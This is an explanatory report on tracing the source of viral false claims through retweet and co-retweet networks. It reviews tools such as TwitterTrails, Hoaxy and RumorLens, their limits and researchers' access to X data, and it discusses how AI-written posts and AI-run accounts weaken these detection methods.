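# Tracing the source of viral false claims through retweet networks, and its use against AI-generated disinformation campaigns

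## What a retweet record shows, and what counts as the source of a claim

Tracing the source of a viral false claim means working backwards from the many social media posts that repeat it to the post, account or people that started it. Most of the research concerns Twitter, now X, because for years Twitter made its posts easy for outsiders to collect. The main evidence is the retweet, which passes on another account's post unchanged (X now calls it a repost). Journalists trace claims to help them decide what to believe. Researchers and platforms also use retweets to look for organised campaigns, since accounts that keep retweeting the same posts may be working together. Campaigns can now use AI to write their posts and run their accounts, and it is not clear how many of the older methods still work against them.

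### What the platform records

X's *Data Dictionary* lists the fields that an outside program can request about a post. The ones that matter here are the author's identifier, the time of posting, the text, a list of other posts that the post refers to, and public counts of retweets, replies, likes, quotes, bookmarks and impressions. A retweet is also a post, with its own author and time. According to X's *Enterprise data dictionary*, it also contains the original post or an identifier for it. So for any retweet in the data, a researcher knows who retweeted whose post, and when.

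A retweet record doesn't show who saw a post. The closest measure is X's impression count, but it doesn't identify viewers. It also counts every appearance on a screen, so one person who scrolls past a post twice adds two impressions. Nor does the record show how a retweeter found the post, which could have been on the author's page or through someone else's retweet, a search or X's recommendations.

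These gaps give every retweet record the same shape. Take five accounts, A to E:

| Time | Account | What happened | Link in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A | Writes the post | none |
| 9:04 | B | Sees A's post, retweets it | B to A |
| 9:10 | C | Sees B's retweet, retweets | C to A |
| 9:15 | D | Sees C's retweet, retweets | D to A |
| 9:40 | E | Sees A's post, retweets it | E to A |

The record is a star, with the other four accounts linked directly to A. The post actually travelled along a chain from A through B and C to D, with E off to one side, but a reader can't tell from the last column which of the possible paths it took. B must have got the post from A, but C could have got it from A or B, D from any of three accounts and E from any of four, which makes 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 possible paths. For a post with 100 retweets, the same calculation gives a 158-digit number, even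 without allowing for people who found the post some other way.

The loss matters most for accounts in the middle. Without B, the post might never have reached C or D, yet B's score in the record is zero. If B belongs to a campaign that exists only to spread other people's posts to new audiences, B will look useless in the raw data.

*How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) compared raw records from Twitter and Bluesky with paths rebuilt under a range of assumptions. The raw records overstated the influence of original posters and understated that of intermediaries. The size of the error is unknown because nobody outside the platforms has the true paths to check against. Its direction is hard to dispute, because the raw records link every retweet directly to the original post and so give intermediaries no credit. Researchers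 can only guess at the missing links from who follows whom and the order of the retweets, as in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025).

Facebook can log clicks, but even these more detailed records leave room for argument about who passed a post to whom. Suppose B reshares A's post, and C clicks on B's reshare but then presses the share button on A's original. Some researchers at Facebook drew the link from B to C in such cases. A later collaboration with Meta, Facebook's owner, which covered roughly a billion resharing trees, would have drawn it from A to C. DeVerna and colleagues point out that the second rule describes clicking accurately but leaves out B's part in bringing the post to C's attention.

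Bluesky has closed part of the gap by adding a "via" field to its public data. The field supports a feature, announced in Bluesky's *More Control Over Your Notifications* (2025), that can notify users when someone reposts a post they had themselves reposted. Connected Places' *ATmosphere Report* described the field as a welcome way to see how a post travels. With such a field, C's repost would point to B as well as to A, but it would still not list anywhere else C had already seen the post.

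### One claim, many cascades, four "sources"

A cascade is one original post together with all its retweets. A claim is an assertion that can appear in any number of separately written posts. Someone who copies the words of a post, rewrites them or uploads a screenshot starts a new cascade, and the data contain no link back to the old one. A viral claim therefore usually appears as many unconnected star-shaped networks, each with an original post at the centre and its retweets around it. A person or a program has to judge that these posts assert the same thing in order to group them.

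This is why "the source" of a claim is ambiguous. In an invented example, a consultancy working for one candidate shortly before a local election wants low turnout in the east of the town and runs a few dozen accounts under made-up names. At 8:05 one of these accounts, with 40 followers, posts that the buses will not run on polling day. Nobody retweets it. A local blogger sees the post, believes it, and repeats the claim in her own words at 9:20. Within an hour, 300 people retweet her. At 11:00 a radio presenter with 200,000 followers retweets the blogger, and by evening her post has 6,000 retweets.

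| Meaning of "source" | In this case | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| First known post: the earliest post carrying the claim in the data collected | The 8:05 post | Sorting by time, provided the search caught the post |
| Breaking post: the first post carrying the claim that drew substantial attention | The blogger's post | Times, retweet counts and a decision about what "substantial" means |
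| Largest amplifier: the account that brought the claim to the most people | The radio presenter | Follower counts and the jump in retweets after 11:00, which are only indirect evidence |
| Operator: the person or organisation that plans the campaign and runs its accounts | The consultancy | Evidence from outside the retweet record |

The first row uses the word "known" because the claim may have appeared earlier than the collected posts show. If the consultancy had tried the claim at 7:50 from another account and then deleted the post, a researcher collecting posts that evening would still list the 8:05 post first. The claim might also have begun in a private chat or on another platform.

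The presenter wrote nothing himself, so the record shows him as just one of 6,000 retweeters and attributes all of the spread to the blogger. The blogger made an honest mistake. A newspaper that named her as the source of the rumour would be right that hers was the breaking post, but most readers would think it was accusing her of what the consultancy did. *Investigating Rumor Propagation with TwitterTrails* (Finn, Metaxas and Mustafaraj, 2014) presents TwitterTrails, a tool built for journalists that looks for the breaking post.

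The operator is the hardest to identify. Retweet data can suggest that one person or group runs several accounts, but naming them requires other evidence, such as login records, payments or a leak.

### Three networks from one table

A single cascade forms a star, but the retweets of many posts combine into a network, which is commonly drawn in three ways. In the table below, P, Q and R are authors, and P has written two posts. U, V and W are accounts that retweet.

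| Retweeter | P's first post | P's second post | Q's post | R's post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | yes | | yes | |
| V | yes | | yes | |
| W | | yes | | yes |

The **retweet network** links two accounts when one has retweeted the other. Here, U and V each link to P and Q, and W links to P and R, making six links in total. The direction of the arrows varies between studies. TwitterTrails draws them from the retweeter to the retweeted account, while *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) draws them in the direction the message travels, from the retweeted account to the retweeter.

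The **co-retweeted network** keeps only the authors, and links two of them if a third account retweeted both. P and Q get a link of weight 2 because U and V each retweeted both. P and R get a link of weight 1 because only W retweeted both. Q and R get no link. In *The Co-retweeted Network and Its Applications for Measuring the Perceived Political Polarization*, Finn, Mustafaraj and Metaxas compared this to the way librarians treat two papers as related if many later papers cite both. They applied it to the 2012 US presidential debates. Prominent accounts seldom retweet one another, so only 550 of the 1,500 most retweeted accounts were connected in the plain retweet network. The co-retweeted network split into two clear groups, one liberal and one conservative.

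The **co-retweet network** keeps only the retweeters and links two of them if they retweeted the same posts. U and V get a link of weight 2. W gets no link to either, because W retweeted a different post by P.

Let M be a matrix with a row for each retweeter and a column for each author, with a 1 wherever the retweeter has retweeted that author. The co-retweeted weights are the off-diagonal entries of MᵀM, and the diagonal entries are the number of accounts that retweeted each author. Let N be the same kind of matrix, but with a column for each post instead of each author. The co-retweet weights are the off-diagonal entries of NNᵀ.

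These last two networks have similar names but show different things. A heavy link between P and Q means that they share an audience, though they may never have heard of each other. People use the co-retweet network to hunt for campaigns because a heavy link between U and V means that they behave alike, which is a reason to look at both more closely.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (Falkenberg, Zollo and colleagues, 2023) presents a "co-retweet network" that links politicians who share at least two retweeters, which is a co-retweeted network by the definitions above. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) uses "co-retweet" as this report does, for the sharing of identical posts. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) uses it for users who repeatedly amplify the same accounts, even if they choose different posts. Under that rule,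 W would gain a weak link to U and to V, because all three retweeted P. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check what the nodes are and whether the links count posts or authors.

### Coordination, and how to score a detector

Coordinated behaviour means unusually similar actions by several accounts, whether or not the accounts are fake. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) assume that ordinary users act more or less independently, and treat a surprising lack of independence as evidence of coordination. Their method does not distinguish bots from people, or malicious groups from harmless ones. Popular content can cause false positives, because there is nothing unusual about two accounts sharing a meme that everyone is sharing. The method can also flag a fan club, whose members are in a sense coordinated.

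Coordinated inauthentic behaviour, a term from Meta, is coordinated behaviour that relies on accounts which misrepresent who runs them. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* describes fake accounts as "central to the operation". The retweet record does not show who really runs an account, so it can support a finding of coordination but cannot by itself support one of inauthenticity. Di Marco and colleagues describe only coordinated behaviour in their data on the 2019 UK election, because they could not establish whether the accounts were authentic. They use "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for campaigns that a platform had investigated and taken down.

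Tests of detection methods often report precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign, and recall is the share of the campaign's accounts that the method flags. If 50 of 1,000 accounts belong to a campaign and a detector flags 40 accounts, 30 of them correctly, its precision is 75% (30 of 40) and its recall is 60% (30 of 50). Raising the threshold for flagging an account usually improves precision but lowers recall. Pacheco and colleagues favour precision over recall, and they still recommend that a person inspect the suspicious groups.

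The third measure, ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen organic account (one outside the campaign). It does not depend on any one threshold. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

When campaign accounts are rare, a detector can have a high ROC-AUC even though most of the accounts it flags are organic. For example, a detector might catch 90% of campaign accounts and wrongly flag 5% of organic ones. Among 100,000 accounts that include 100 from a campaign, it would flag 90 correctly and 4,995 wrongly, a precision of under 2%.

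### What AI can supply to a campaign

AI can help a disinformation campaign write posts, produce images, create fake personas and run accounts. A language model can phrase one claim in hundreds of ways, and image and video generators can produce the supposed evidence for it. Fake personas were an early use. JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) describes an operation in Cuba whose fake accounts had AI-generated profile pictures. Di Marco and colleagues cite evidence that agents built on language models can also reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control. The effect on tracing depends heavily on which of these jobs the AI does. Rewording makes it harder to see that two cascades carry the same claim, but it doesn't change the retweet links. An agent that decides which posts to retweet, and when, can change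 those links, and could be instructed to avoid the similarity that the co-retweet network depends on.

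## Collecting the posts that carry a claim

A tool that traces a claim can only identify the earliest post it has collected. If its search misses the 8:05 post about the buses, the blogger's post will come first in the data. Later steps can't correct this, because they use only the posts the search found.

### Keyword search in TwitterTrails

A TwitterTrails user starts from a single post and chooses search words from it, or adds others. Finn and colleagues demonstrate this with a false report from March 2014 that a plane was in the sea off Gran Canaria (the object was actually a tugboat). They searched for "gran canaria", "imagen" (Spanish for "picture"), "airplane" and "telde", the name of a nearby town. To help the user choose, the tool fetches the last 100 posts containing a candidate word and scores how closely they relate to each other and to the starting post.

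Each keyword goes to Twitter as a separate query. The user then decides which of the downloaded posts belong to the story by marking words as required, optional or excluded:

- A post must contain the required words (all of them or at least one, as the user prefers).
- It must contain some minimum number of the optional words, which can be zero.
- A single excluded word rules it out.

For the plane story, the team made "avión" (plane) the only required word and set the optional minimum to zero. These rules only filter posts that the tool has already downloaded, so adjusting them can't recover a post that no query found.

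Twitter's search reached back only six to nine days, and TwitterTrails took at most 18,000 posts per keyword. Twitter returned the newest posts first, so a search that hit the limit missed the oldest posts, which matter most for finding an origin. The plane story peaked at almost 2,000 posts in ten minutes, and at that rate 18,000 posts cover only an hour and a half. Finn and colleagues began their search 71 minutes after the story broke, early enough to catch the first posts. A reporter who searched for an equally busy story the next morning could have collected 18,000 posts without getting any from the first hour.

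### Links and trained classifiers

Hoaxy, a tool from Indiana University, searches for links instead of words. It collects posts that link to fact-checks or to articles from a list of low-credibility websites. Rewording or translating a post doesn't hide it, because the web address stays the same. But the list has to be compiled in advance, and the method misses claims posted without a link. It would miss both the consultancy's post about the buses and the blogger's.

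RumorLens, from the University of Michigan, trains a separate classifier for each rumour. Paul Resnick, whose team built it, described it in 2014. It first looks for posts that express doubt, such as "Is this true?", and treats three similar ones as a candidate rumour. In a fairly quiet month it found about 90 candidates a day. In a collection of posts about the Boston Marathon bombing it found 110 rumours, which were detectable on average ten minutes after the first post about them. Its weakness is that it can't detect a false claim until some people have posted doubts about it.

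Once someone picks a rumour, the system generates more search queries to find related posts. People label about 200 posts as spreading the rumour, correcting it or unrelated to it. A classifier learns from those labels and sorts the rest, which can number in the thousands. Resnick called the accuracy high but gave no figure. The labelling has to start again with every new rumour, and the classifier can't sort posts that no query found. Resnick's example is the 2014 unrest in Ferguson, Missouri. A journalist who followed the hashtag #IfTheyGunnedMeDown might never have seen the roughly opposite view expressed under #WeAreDarrenWilson.

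### Matching one claim across rewordings

Keyword search works best when people who repeat a story also repeat its words. With a language model, a campaign can avoid doing that at almost no cost. Suppose the consultancy asks a model for different ways to say that the buses won't run on polling day, which is a Thursday, and gets these three:

1. No buses in the east of town on polling day, so plan ahead.
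2. If you need a lift to vote on Thursday you're out of luck, the drivers have been told to stay home.
3. Gran always takes the number 12 to the polls. Just heard the depot's shut Thursday.

| Search rule | Rewordings found | What else comes in |
|---|---|---|
| "buses" and "polling day" | 1 | The council's notice that buses will run as normal on polling day |
| "buses", or "Thursday" together with "vote" or "polls" | 1, 2 and 3 | Complaints about late buses, and a large share of posts about the election |

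As an invented example of the trade-off, suppose 400 posts carry the claim. The strict rule returns 150 posts, of which 100 carry it, so its precision is 67% and its recall is 25%. The loose rule returns 20,000 posts, including all 400, so its recall is 100%, but its precision is 2%, and a person or a program has to filter out the other 19,600. The loose rule also worked here only because whoever wrote it had seen the rewordings. A fourth rewording might contain none of the rule's words.

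Researchers usually make that sifting manageable with sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, often several hundred, and is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Models trained on translations can place a Spanish post near its English equivalent. The standard measure of closeness between two lists, *a* and *b*, is the cosine of the angle between them, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A researcher keeps the posts whose cosine with the claim is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold brings in freer rewordings but also more irrelevant posts.

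Posts can be close in meaning without making the same claim. "The buses will run on polling day" and "the buses will not run on polling day" share a subject and nearly all their words, so an embedding model may place them close together. The third rewording has the opposite problem, since it only implies the claim and leaves readers to infer from the closed depot that there are no buses. One remedy is a second pass in which a language model compares each shortlisted post with the claim and classifies the post as asserting it, denying it or doing neither. This is slower and costs more per post than comparing embeddings, so it makes sense to shortlist first.

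TwitterTrails identifies denials with a short list of words such as "hoax", "fake" and "untrue". When Finn and colleagues checked a couple of stories, the list was correct about 80% of the time. They acknowledge that it misses sarcasm and slang.

Rewording also undermines one of the tool's warning signs. TwitterTrails gives posts with similar wording the same colour on its graph. Finn and colleagues read many colours as a sign of several independent sources, and many posts in one colour as a possible reason for suspicion. That was sensible when varied wording took many people or one very patient person. A single operator can now produce posts in many colours, so varied wording is much weaker evidence of independence.

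Researchers still need to collect widely, even with better matching. Programs request data from X through its API (application programming interface), which searches by words and filters, not by meaning. A researcher therefore has to download the loose rule's 20,000 posts before an embedding model can pick out the 400. Language models can help by suggesting search terms, much as RumorLens generated its extra queries, but the search will still miss a post that shares no words with any of the queries.

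A program can match images by giving each one a fingerprint. A simple method shrinks the picture to a small grey grid, say 8 by 8, and records whether each square is brighter or darker than the average, which gives a string of 64 ones and zeros. Resizing or recompressing the picture usually changes only a few of these digits, so the program can recognise a copy by counting the differences. It can miss a heavily cropped copy or a newly generated picture of the same scene, and an image model could generate a new one for every post. For screenshots of text, software can extract the words and match them like any other text.

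### Posts that a search will not return

Deleted posts are the most obvious gap in the collected data. When an author deletes a post on X, its retweets disappear too, and when X suspends an account, all of its posts disappear from public view. A researcher who collects posts after a takedown may therefore find many from people the campaign fooled but very few from the campaign's own accounts.

Replies to a deleted post and quotes of it survive, and they carry its identifier. On X, the identifier of any post since late 2010 encodes the time of posting. Dividing the identifier by 2²², dropping the remainder and adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives that time in milliseconds since the start of 1970. The sample post numbered 1271111223220809728 in X's *Full-Archive Search Quickstart*, for example, dates to 16:05 UTC on 11 June 2020. A surviving reply can therefore show that a missing post came before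 the first known one, even if nobody can recover what the missing post said.

It is safer to collect posts before they disappear. X's filtered stream delivers matching posts as people publish them, but the researcher has to know in advance what to match. X also wants stored copies to reflect deletions, so a researcher who collected a post in time may still have to discard it. X's *Changelog* describes a service, launched in 2021, to which researchers can upload post identifiers and find out what they must do to make their data reflect "the current state of the content on X".

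Some posts are still public but hard to find. In August 2026 a developer found that X's in-app search had stopped returning posts that were at least seven days old and had no likes (*X search stops showing older posts*, 2026). This may be a bug, and it may not affect the paid API. He notes that X's help pages have carried a warning since at least 2023 that posts more than a week old may not appear. Such a filter is especially bad for tracing. The 8:05 post about the buses got no retweets, and if it got no likes either, a journalist searching the app ten days later would not see it.

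X's search mostly returns retweet counts and profile details as they stand at the time of the query, not as they were when the author posted. An account that had 40 followers on the morning of the rumour may have 4,000 by the time someone looks, and its early post will seem more prominent than it was.

Many claims begin somewhere other than X, such as a private WhatsApp group that outsiders can't search. *The Web of False Information* (Zannettou, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2018) describes trolls who use Reddit and 4chan to organise the spread of false stories to larger platforms such as Twitter. The earliest post on X then shows only when the claim arrived there, and its author may have had no part in inventing it.

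### Who can get the data in late 2026

Twitter's data became harder to get in 2023, when the company closed its programme for academics and priced its Enterprise plan at $42,000 a month. That September it also withdrew an older search service, probably the one TwitterTrails used. TwitterTrails is no longer running, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Twitter Trails* (2022), a directory entry last updated in July 2026.

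Access has since become cheaper for small investigations. In February 2026 X launched a pay-per-use plan. X now charges half a cent for each post and one cent for each record in a list of followers. The table applies those prices to a few jobs, assuming that X bills a retweet like any other post:

| Data | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The most TwitterTrails would collect for one keyword | 18,000 posts | $90 |
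| Retweets of the blogger's post | 6,000 retweets | $30 |
| The radio presenter's followers | 200,000 records | $2,000 |

A newsroom could afford to search for most claims at these prices. Downloading follower lists could cost far more than collecting the posts. RumorLens did this for everyone who had posted about a rumour, to estimate how many people it might have reached. According to X's *Usage and Billing*, the plan is also limited to 2 million posts a month, or $10,000 worth, which is ample for one claim but too little for monitoring a large share of the platform.

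In one respect the paid search is better than the one TwitterTrails had. It covers posts back to March 2006, and the user can set a start and an end time. By default it searches only the last 30 days, so the user must set an earlier start to reach older posts. Results still come newest first, but a researcher can search a short period early in the story and avoid paying for thousands of later posts to reach the first ones. X also sells counts of matching posts at a cent or less per request, which a researcher can use to find that period before buying any posts.

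Retweets have become harder to collect. X's *変更履歴*, the Japanese edition of its changelog, records that keyword searches stopped returning them on 4 May 2026. The filtered stream still includes them, but it has to be running while people are retweeting. Anyone who starts later has to find the original posts and then look up the retweets of each one. This adds little work for a claim with one big cascade, but a campaign that spreads hundreds of reworded posts requires hundreds of separate lookups, and missing an original post means missing all its retweets.

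X describes the cheaper plan as intended for hobbyists, commercial prototypes and applications with "a limited number of end-users" (quoted in Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). That description doesn't mention academic research or journalism, so it isn't obvious whether researchers and journalists may use the plan. Commercial users still need the Enterprise plan.

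In the EU, researchers have a legal claim to data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to very large platforms, which Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains are ones that the European Commission designates on the basis that 10% of the EU population visit them monthly. It offers two routes:

- **Public data.** Researchers who study "systemic risks" in the EU can ask a platform for data that anyone can see on it. They must be independent of commercial interests, which would rule out many newsrooms.
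- **Internal data.** Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can request data that the public can't see. In principle, this could include records of who saw a post, which the retweet record lacks.

X is on the list, and the Commission added Reddit in August 2026, so the law now covers one of the platforms where Zannettou and colleagues saw false stories being organised.

Enforcement has been slow. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Act (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). One of the three breaches was that X obstructed researchers' access to public data, for example by forbidding them to scrape it (copy it automatically from the website). X had 90 working days to correct this (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services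 Act*). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for complying and gave it six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, 2026, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*). Researchers may therefore not see the full effect before January 2027.

X and its owner, Elon Musk, are asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The US government has applied to join the case on their side, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the Commission intends to defend the fine. If the court annuls the whole decision, X will be under less pressure to open its data, though Article 40 will still apply.

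Bluesky publishes every public post, repost and deletion in a live stream that anyone can read for free. A researcher can save the whole stream and run an embedding model over all of it, without having to guess keywords in advance. But Bluesky is much smaller than X.

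## Choosing between the first post and the post that spread the claim

Sorting a collection by time finds the earliest post, but that post may have had nothing to do with the claim's success. TwitterTrails looks for the moment when a claim began to spread widely, and ignores earlier posts that nobody retweeted. With the bus rumour, it would identify the blogger rather than the consultancy. That would show how the town came to hear the claim, but not who planted it.

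### The burst rule

Finn and colleagues divide the collected posts into 10-minute intervals. For each interval, they add up all the retweets its original posts received, including those made after the interval ended. An interval with one post that got 1,000 retweets therefore counts for more than an interval with 100 posts that got one retweet each. They use retweets because they consider retweet counts a guide to how many people saw a post.

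The tool then scores each interval by how sharply its total differs from that of the interval before:

burstiness = 1 − Δt / √(Δt² + Δrt²)

Here Δt is the time between the two intervals and Δrt is the change in the retweet total. If you plot retweets against time and join the two intervals with a line, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between that line and the horizontal. When the line is flat, the cosine is 1 and the score is 0. As the line gets steeper, the score approaches 1. The first interval has nothing before it, so the tool compares it with the average total across all intervals.

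Finn and colleagues don't state the unit of time, and it makes a large difference. In minutes, Δt is 10, so a rise of 100 retweets scores 1 − 10/√(10² + 100²), or 0.90. In seconds, Δt is 600, and the same rise scores almost nothing:

| Rise in retweets | Score with time in minutes | Score with time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

The minutes column also shows how quickly the score levels off as retweets increase. Going from 100 retweets to 1,000 adds only 0.09, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 would add less than 0.01.

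Both problems matter because the tool looks for the first burst, which requires a cut-off. If it picked the highest score instead, neither would matter, because a bigger change scores higher whatever the unit. Finn and colleagues mention "above-average bursts" without giving an exact threshold. Suppose the tool scores any fall in retweets as zero, which the published formula does not do, and takes the first interval with an above-average score. Suppose also that the consultancy posts its bus claim again at 8:30 and has its own accounts retweet it 50 times, and that the only other retweets in ten hours of data are 6,000 of the blogger's post. With time in minutes, the 8:30 post scores 0.80 against an average of about 0.03, so the tool picks it as the breaking post. With time in seconds, it scores 0.003 against an average of about 0.015, so the tool picks the blogger's post.

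An operator with a few dozen accounts might therefore also be able to choose which post the tool treats as the break. The operator could promote a decoy post from an innocent-looking account, or give a burst of retweets to a real person who happened to say something similar.

### Falls and late retweets

The formula squares the change in retweets, so a fall scores as highly as a rise of the same size. In the original bus example, without the extra post at 8:30, ten hours of data contain 60 intervals and 6,000 retweets, an average of 100 per interval. With time in minutes, three intervals get a score above zero:

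| Interval | Retweets received by its posts | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 to 8:10 | 0 | 100 (the average) | 0.90 |
| 9:20 to 9:30 | 6,000 | 0 | 0.998 |
| 9:30 to 9:40 | 0 | 6,000 | 0.998 |

The first interval contains only the consultancy's post, which had no retweets, but it gets a high score because it is far below average. Applied literally, a rule that takes the first above-average score would pick the post the tool is designed to skip. This didn't happen when TwitterTrails analysed the plane rumour, where the earliest post in the data also had no retweets, so its code probably handled falls in a way the published formula omits. Counting only rises would fix the problem.

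Whether counting later retweets helps is harder to judge. Suppose the radio presenter had retweeted the consultancy's 8:05 post at 11:00 instead of the blogger's. The tool would have counted thousands of retweets in the 8:00 interval and dated the break to just after eight, almost three hours before most people saw the claim. It would have identified the right post but the wrong time, and the presenter's role would be hard to spot. The result can also change between searches, since a post with few retweets at 10:00 may have thousands by the evening.

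A researcher who has the time of each retweet can avoid this by counting only the retweets a post received in, say, its first hour. Comparing that count with the final one would show which posts spread immediately and which spread only after a larger account shared them. This method requires data on individual retweets, which researchers now have to look up post by post on X.

### Reading the propagation graph

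The burst rule selects an interval, and it is up to the user to work out which post in it mattered. TwitterTrails helps by plotting about a hundred posts from around the break on what it calls a propagation graph. Each post is a circle:

- Its horizontal position shows when the author posted it.
- Its height shows how many retweets it received.
- Its size shows how many followers the author has, on a logarithmic scale.
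- Its colour matches that of other posts with similar wording.
- A blue border means that the author's account is verified.

A large circle near the bottom is a post from a prominent account that few people passed on. A small circle near the top is more interesting, because it is a post from an obscure account that spread widely, perhaps with help. The graph plots only original posts, so a user looking at the bus rumour would see the blogger's circle near the top but no circle for the radio presenter.

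The graph in the 2014 version started at the break and left out what led up to it. The later examples below also cover some hours before the break, and in the Pizzagate case those hours contain the most useful evidence.

The blue border has lost most of its meaning. Verified accounts used to belong mainly to news organisations and well-known people, though that didn't make them reliable. X now sells the tick and gives buyers' posts more prominence in other users' feeds.

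### The plane that was a tugboat

The false report of a plane in the sea off Gran Canaria is the clearest case of TwitterTrails selecting a later post over the first known one. At 10:49, US Eastern time, a local journalist posted that a plane had crashed and tagged two accounts that publish emergency information. Nobody retweeted her. At 10:53, a sports reporter posted a blurry photograph of what looked like a plane in the water, and 554 accounts retweeted him. TwitterTrails identified his post as the one that broke the story. Finn and colleagues argue that the negligible visibility of the journalist's post makes her an "unlikely originator".

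That is a fair reason not to call hers the breaking post, but a post with no retweets can still have an effect. One of the accounts she tagged belonged to the islands' emergency service. At 11:01 the service confirmed from that account that a plane had come down. Tagging an account normally notifies it, so the service may have acted on her post. It may instead have seen the photograph or taken a phone call.

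It is also possible that the two journalists saw the same tugboat. In that case, the claim began independently as two honest mistakes and has no single source.

The emergency service corrected itself at 11:09, before the story peaked at around 11:30. Metaxas, Finn and Mustafaraj (2015), in *Using TwitterTrails.com to Investigate Rumor Propagation*, add that news organisations kept repeating the false report for more than an hour after the correction. Those organisations' accounts would reveal more about why so many people believed the report than either of the first two posts.

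### The refugee with the flag

In September 2015, a photograph circulated that appeared to show a refugee attacking German police with an ISIS flag. Metaxas and Finn use the photograph to demonstrate a later version of the tool in *Investigating the infamous #Pizzagate conspiracy theory* (2019). They searched for "refugee isis flag" and collected about 10,000 posts.

The earliest post, from 9 September, was about "false flag" conspiracies and happened to contain all three words. The first post to make the claim about the photograph came on 13 September and got 20 retweets. The tool placed the break two days later, when an account with over 60,000 followers called the picture "a complete lie" in a post that got 50 retweets.

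The breaking post was a denial. The burst rule counts retweets of any post that matches the search, whether it spreads the claim or debunks it. Most of the posts in the collection contained the word "lie". The most retweeted account belonged to *The Independent*, a British newspaper, which sent six nearly identical posts debunking the photograph and got 866 retweets. Metaxas and Finn conclude that journalists eager to debunk the rumour did more to make it known than the people who spread it.

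That may be true of the posts they collected, but the denial began with a remark that readers had probably seen the picture already. This suggests that the photograph had spread in places the search didn't cover, perhaps on Facebook, in German, or in posts that showed the picture without those three words. If so, the collection contains the debunking of a popular rumour but few of the posts that spread it.

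The obvious remedy is to separate posts that make a claim from posts that deny it, and look for a burst in each group. TwitterTrails flagged denials with a word list, but used them to measure scepticism, not to find the break. A language model would sort the posts better than a word list. A user would then see when the claim took off, if it ever did, and when the denial took off.

### Pizzagate

The Pizzagate conspiracy theory falsely claimed that leading Democrats were abusing children in the basement of a Washington pizza restaurant. It spread shortly before the US presidential election of 8 November 2016, and that December a believer fired a gun inside the restaurant. News reports had dated the first use of the hashtag #Pizzagate to 7 November, but Metaxas and Finn found that a trolling account, which Twitter later suspended, had used it at about 3:30 a.m. Eastern time on 6 November.

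They ran their search on 2 December, when Twitter's search reached back only about a week, so it shouldn't have returned the hashtag's first known use, a post from 6 November. But TwitterTrails also fetches older posts that the collected ones refer to, a feature they describe in connection with the flag story. The 6 November post was probably in the data because somebody was still retweeting, quoting or answering it in late November.

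A post found this way is still good evidence that the hashtag existed by 6 November, which is enough to correct the news reports. But someone could have used it sooner, because the data would have missed an earlier post that people had stopped mentioning. The timeline has the same problem. Older posts entered the data only when recent ones pointed to them, so early November would look quiet even if it hadn't been. This weakens Metaxas and Finn's conclusion that the rumour got little attention on Twitter for much of November.

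The first use of the hashtag also differs from the origin of the claim. The search covered only "#Pizzagate", so it missed anyone who made the accusation without the hashtag. Metaxas and Finn write that the rumour spread on Reddit before it reached the larger platforms, and its supposed evidence came from hacked emails that WikiLeaks had published. The troll may have been the first to use the hashtag on Twitter for an accusation that others had already made.

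The finding about how the claim reached Turkey is more useful. *Critical Analysis of News Propagation Online*, the research team's blog at Wellesley College, reports that the breaking post came from a pro-government Turkish journalist and was the first to pass 3,000 retweets. On the propagation graph, the column of circles just before his post belongs to a troll account that posted in Turkish and at least one other language. The account was only minutes old when it first posted, and it sent at least 118 posts about conspiracy theories in the few hours before the journalist took up the story.

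Metaxas and Finn conclude that the troll prompted him. This is plausible, and the age of the account makes it look like a deliberate effort. But most of their evidence is about timing. They don't report that he replied to the troll, followed it or copied its wording, any of which would make the case much stronger.

### Two meanings of "originator"

Anyone comparing these studies needs to know that the team changed its use of the word "originator". In 2014 and 2015 it meant whoever made the story widely known. By 2019 it meant whoever wrote the first relevant post, and "broke the story" had become a separate question. The three cases look like this in the terms used here:

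| Case | First known post | Breaking post |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | Journalist at 10:49, no retweets | Sports reporter at 10:53, 554 retweeters |
| Refugee flag | Post of 13 September, 20 retweets | Denial of 15 September, 50 retweets |
| #Pizzagate | Troll on 6 November (first known use of the hashtag) | Turkish journalist, over 3,000 retweets |

Under the 2014 definition, the person who called the flag story a lie would count as its "originator". The plane story's originator would be the woman whom the 2014 paper explicitly rejected, if the 2019 definition were used instead.

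### The case for ignoring unseen posts, and the case against

The best reason to ignore an early post that nobody shared is that it may be a coincidence. After a shocking event, thousands of people speculate, and some of them will guess the claim that later goes viral. Suppose people with no connection to a rumour post some version of it at random times, averaging one post an hour between them. The chance that at least one of them does so in the hour before the break is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. Such a post is therefore almost no evidence of where the rumour started. It may not even be about the claim, as with the "false flag" post in the refugee case.

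A tool that names the first poster as the "source" could also expose someone with 40 followers who made a bad guess to a great deal of abuse. The person who wrote the breaking post did at least put the claim in front of a large audience.

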